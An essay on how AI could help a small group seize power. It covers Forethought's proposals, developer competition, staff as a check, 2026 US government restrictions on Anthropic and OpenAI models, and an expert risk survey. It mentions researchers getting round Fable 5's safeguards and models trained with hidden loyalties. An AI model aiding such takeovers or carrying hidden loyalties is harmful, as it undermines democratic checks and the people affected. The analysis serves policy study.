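Forethought's researchers accept that if everyone had equally good AI, a small group would struggle to take over a country, because people could keep one another in check. The leading companies' released models were similarly capable in late 2026, which already limits how each company treats its customers. Willison (2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*) thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 forced Anthropic to abandon a plan to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use.

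A rival company with a similar model could stop a coup only if it noticed what was happening and was willing to act, and it might not know what its competitor's unreleased models could do. The people with the rival AI would also need some means of resisting. For example, an opposition party with the same AI adviser as the president would still not command the army.

Competition between developers can help a government get round a refusal. Suppose a government wants AI for an abusive purpose and each developer has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. With only one developer, the government has a 20 per cent chance of getting what it wants. With three that decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). Having several developers protects people well against any one company, but less well against a government that can buy from all of them.

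### Staff who refuse

A company needs skilled staff to build frontier AI, and those staff can refuse to help or can tell the public. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work, so the protest affected the Pentagon less than it affected Google.

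OpenAI's staff had more success in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring back Sam Altman. But they were overruling the board that was supposed to supervise him, and employees limit a leader's power only if they disagree with what the leader is doing.

A plot that needs many people is also harder to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about the plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.4 per cent. If only five know, it falls to 23 per cent. An AI that did the work of the other 95 would remove most of this protection.

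Forethought's reply to the objection depends on AI being able to do nearly all of the staff's work. OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, so the company could not yet do without its researchers.

AI systems that replace staff could also take over part of their role as a check on leaders. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, restrict even senior executives' use of models without safeguards, and check for hidden loyalties. A chief executive could try to remove these protections later, but that would be riskier while the company still employed many people who understood them.

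### How the US government used its power in 2026

In 2026 the United States tested its power to restrain companies on two of the leading AI developers.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's foreign employees, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

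The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that several older and weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it had obeyed the order at once. It then trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

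OpenAI complied when the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company said this should not become the long-term default. After more government testing, OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July.

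Officially, OpenAI had a choice, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licensing. A White House official also told reporters that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Think tanks on the left and the right disputed this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the testing framework voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as compulsory approval in practice.

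The Pentagon met more resistance from Anthropic. It began using Claude in March 2025 and later insisted that the model be available for every lawful use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon used two laws to declare the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

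The courts split over the designations. In August a federal judge in California found that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and in November the government urged it not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case.

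The June events are strong evidence that a government can control what an AI company sells. The Pentagon dispute suggests that changing a company's policy is harder. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but that did not prevent Anthropic's very large stock-market listing in November.

In each case, though, officials reacted to something they knew about, such as a public product, a planned launch or the terms of a contract. They might not notice a model that a company used only internally. If AI research became much faster, even the three weeks that Fable 5 was off the market could be a long time. A company might also avoid a confrontation by making itself useful to politicians, as the East India Company did for many years before Parliament took control of it.

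### Whether state control spreads power or moves it

The June order left fewer people with access to the best AI. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost it. The order did not bar the company's American staff from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, but only to US organisations that the government had approved. Officials also had to approve each of GPT-5.6's first customers. For those weeks, a few officials decided who could use the newest AI, much as a few managers at Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos in April.

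That power is easy to abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, and that demands which begin with safety could end with limits on free speech. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that the June order was really about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. No court has ruled on that, but in the Pentagon dispute the California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

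The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that if an army relies on an AI and the supplier can build limits into it, a few unelected managers can decide what the army does. The appeals court's majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered restrictions that a contractor enforces openly.

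To help prevent coups, Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal, because human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. If courts treat built-in refusals as a security risk, suppliers who include them could lose military contracts. Congress could avoid this by writing the limits into law, so that they would not depend on the conscience of a company or a president.

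Government control spreads power only if people outside the small group in charge can overrule it. The courts did so in August. Just Security argues that they would also quickly block compulsory licensing of AI models unless Congress had authorised it. But OpenAI complied without a formal order, so the courts had nothing to review. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not check whether officials were following it.

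Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Forethought's researchers would go further by giving the legislature its own technical experts, having the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and barring any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

### Whether dangerous technology needs a few guardians

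Spreading AI widely has dangers of its own. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people. He argued that civilisation might survive such a discovery only with extremely effective policing and some form of global government, though he recognised that both could make tyranny easier.

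AI that could design weapons would create a similar problem. If everyone had it, nobody could use it to dominate the rest, but a few murderous people could do terrible damage. Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos was a milder version of this argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attempts to keep AI in a few hands make society more fragile. A single leak or new competitor can defeat the restriction, and everyone else will have had little practice defending themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences that work no matter who has the AI, such as better software security. Platformer noted that restricting Mythos also made Anthropic's copy much more attractive to thieves.

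A restriction's usefulness depends on what defenders can do before it fails. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it was trying to gain time, which software companies could use to repair their programs. Six months would be much less useful against an engineered disease, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than sending out a software update. The AI would then have to stay restricted for years, which would give the people who control it more opportunity to misuse it.

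The division between Fable and Mythos shows that a company can sometimes withhold a few dangerous abilities and sell the rest. This works less well for political strategy and persuasion, because they are hard to separate from ordinary planning and writing. That is partly reassuring, because when a model with those skills goes on sale, a would-be dictator's opponents can buy it too. The danger comes in the months before release, or if the company never releases the model.

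Forethought recommends sharing even the most dangerous AI abilities among several independent groups, which could watch one another, rather than leaving them to one chief executive or president. Each extra group makes theft or misuse a little more likely, so the right number depends on the ability. Two hundred organisations may be reasonable for finding software flaws but far too many for designing a virus.

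### How experts rated the risk

In late 2025, 272 AI experts compared this danger with 23 others for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For risks within their own expertise, the experts estimated how severe the harm would be by 2030 and how likely it was to be catastrophic. They made these estimates twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the four risks with the highest severity scores.

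| Risk | Severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, though the top four were very close. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

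The experts' average estimate of 18 per cent covers more than the risk of a coup, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could be the collapse of democracy around the world, more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than half of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. An expert who expected a few companies to take most of the profits, and nobody to overthrow a government, could still have given a high number. The average is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 25 per cent.

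The experts thought precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One participant explained that centralisation is hard to reverse by technical means because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it. The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, but Forethought thinks the leaders of those organisations are the most likely to seize power.
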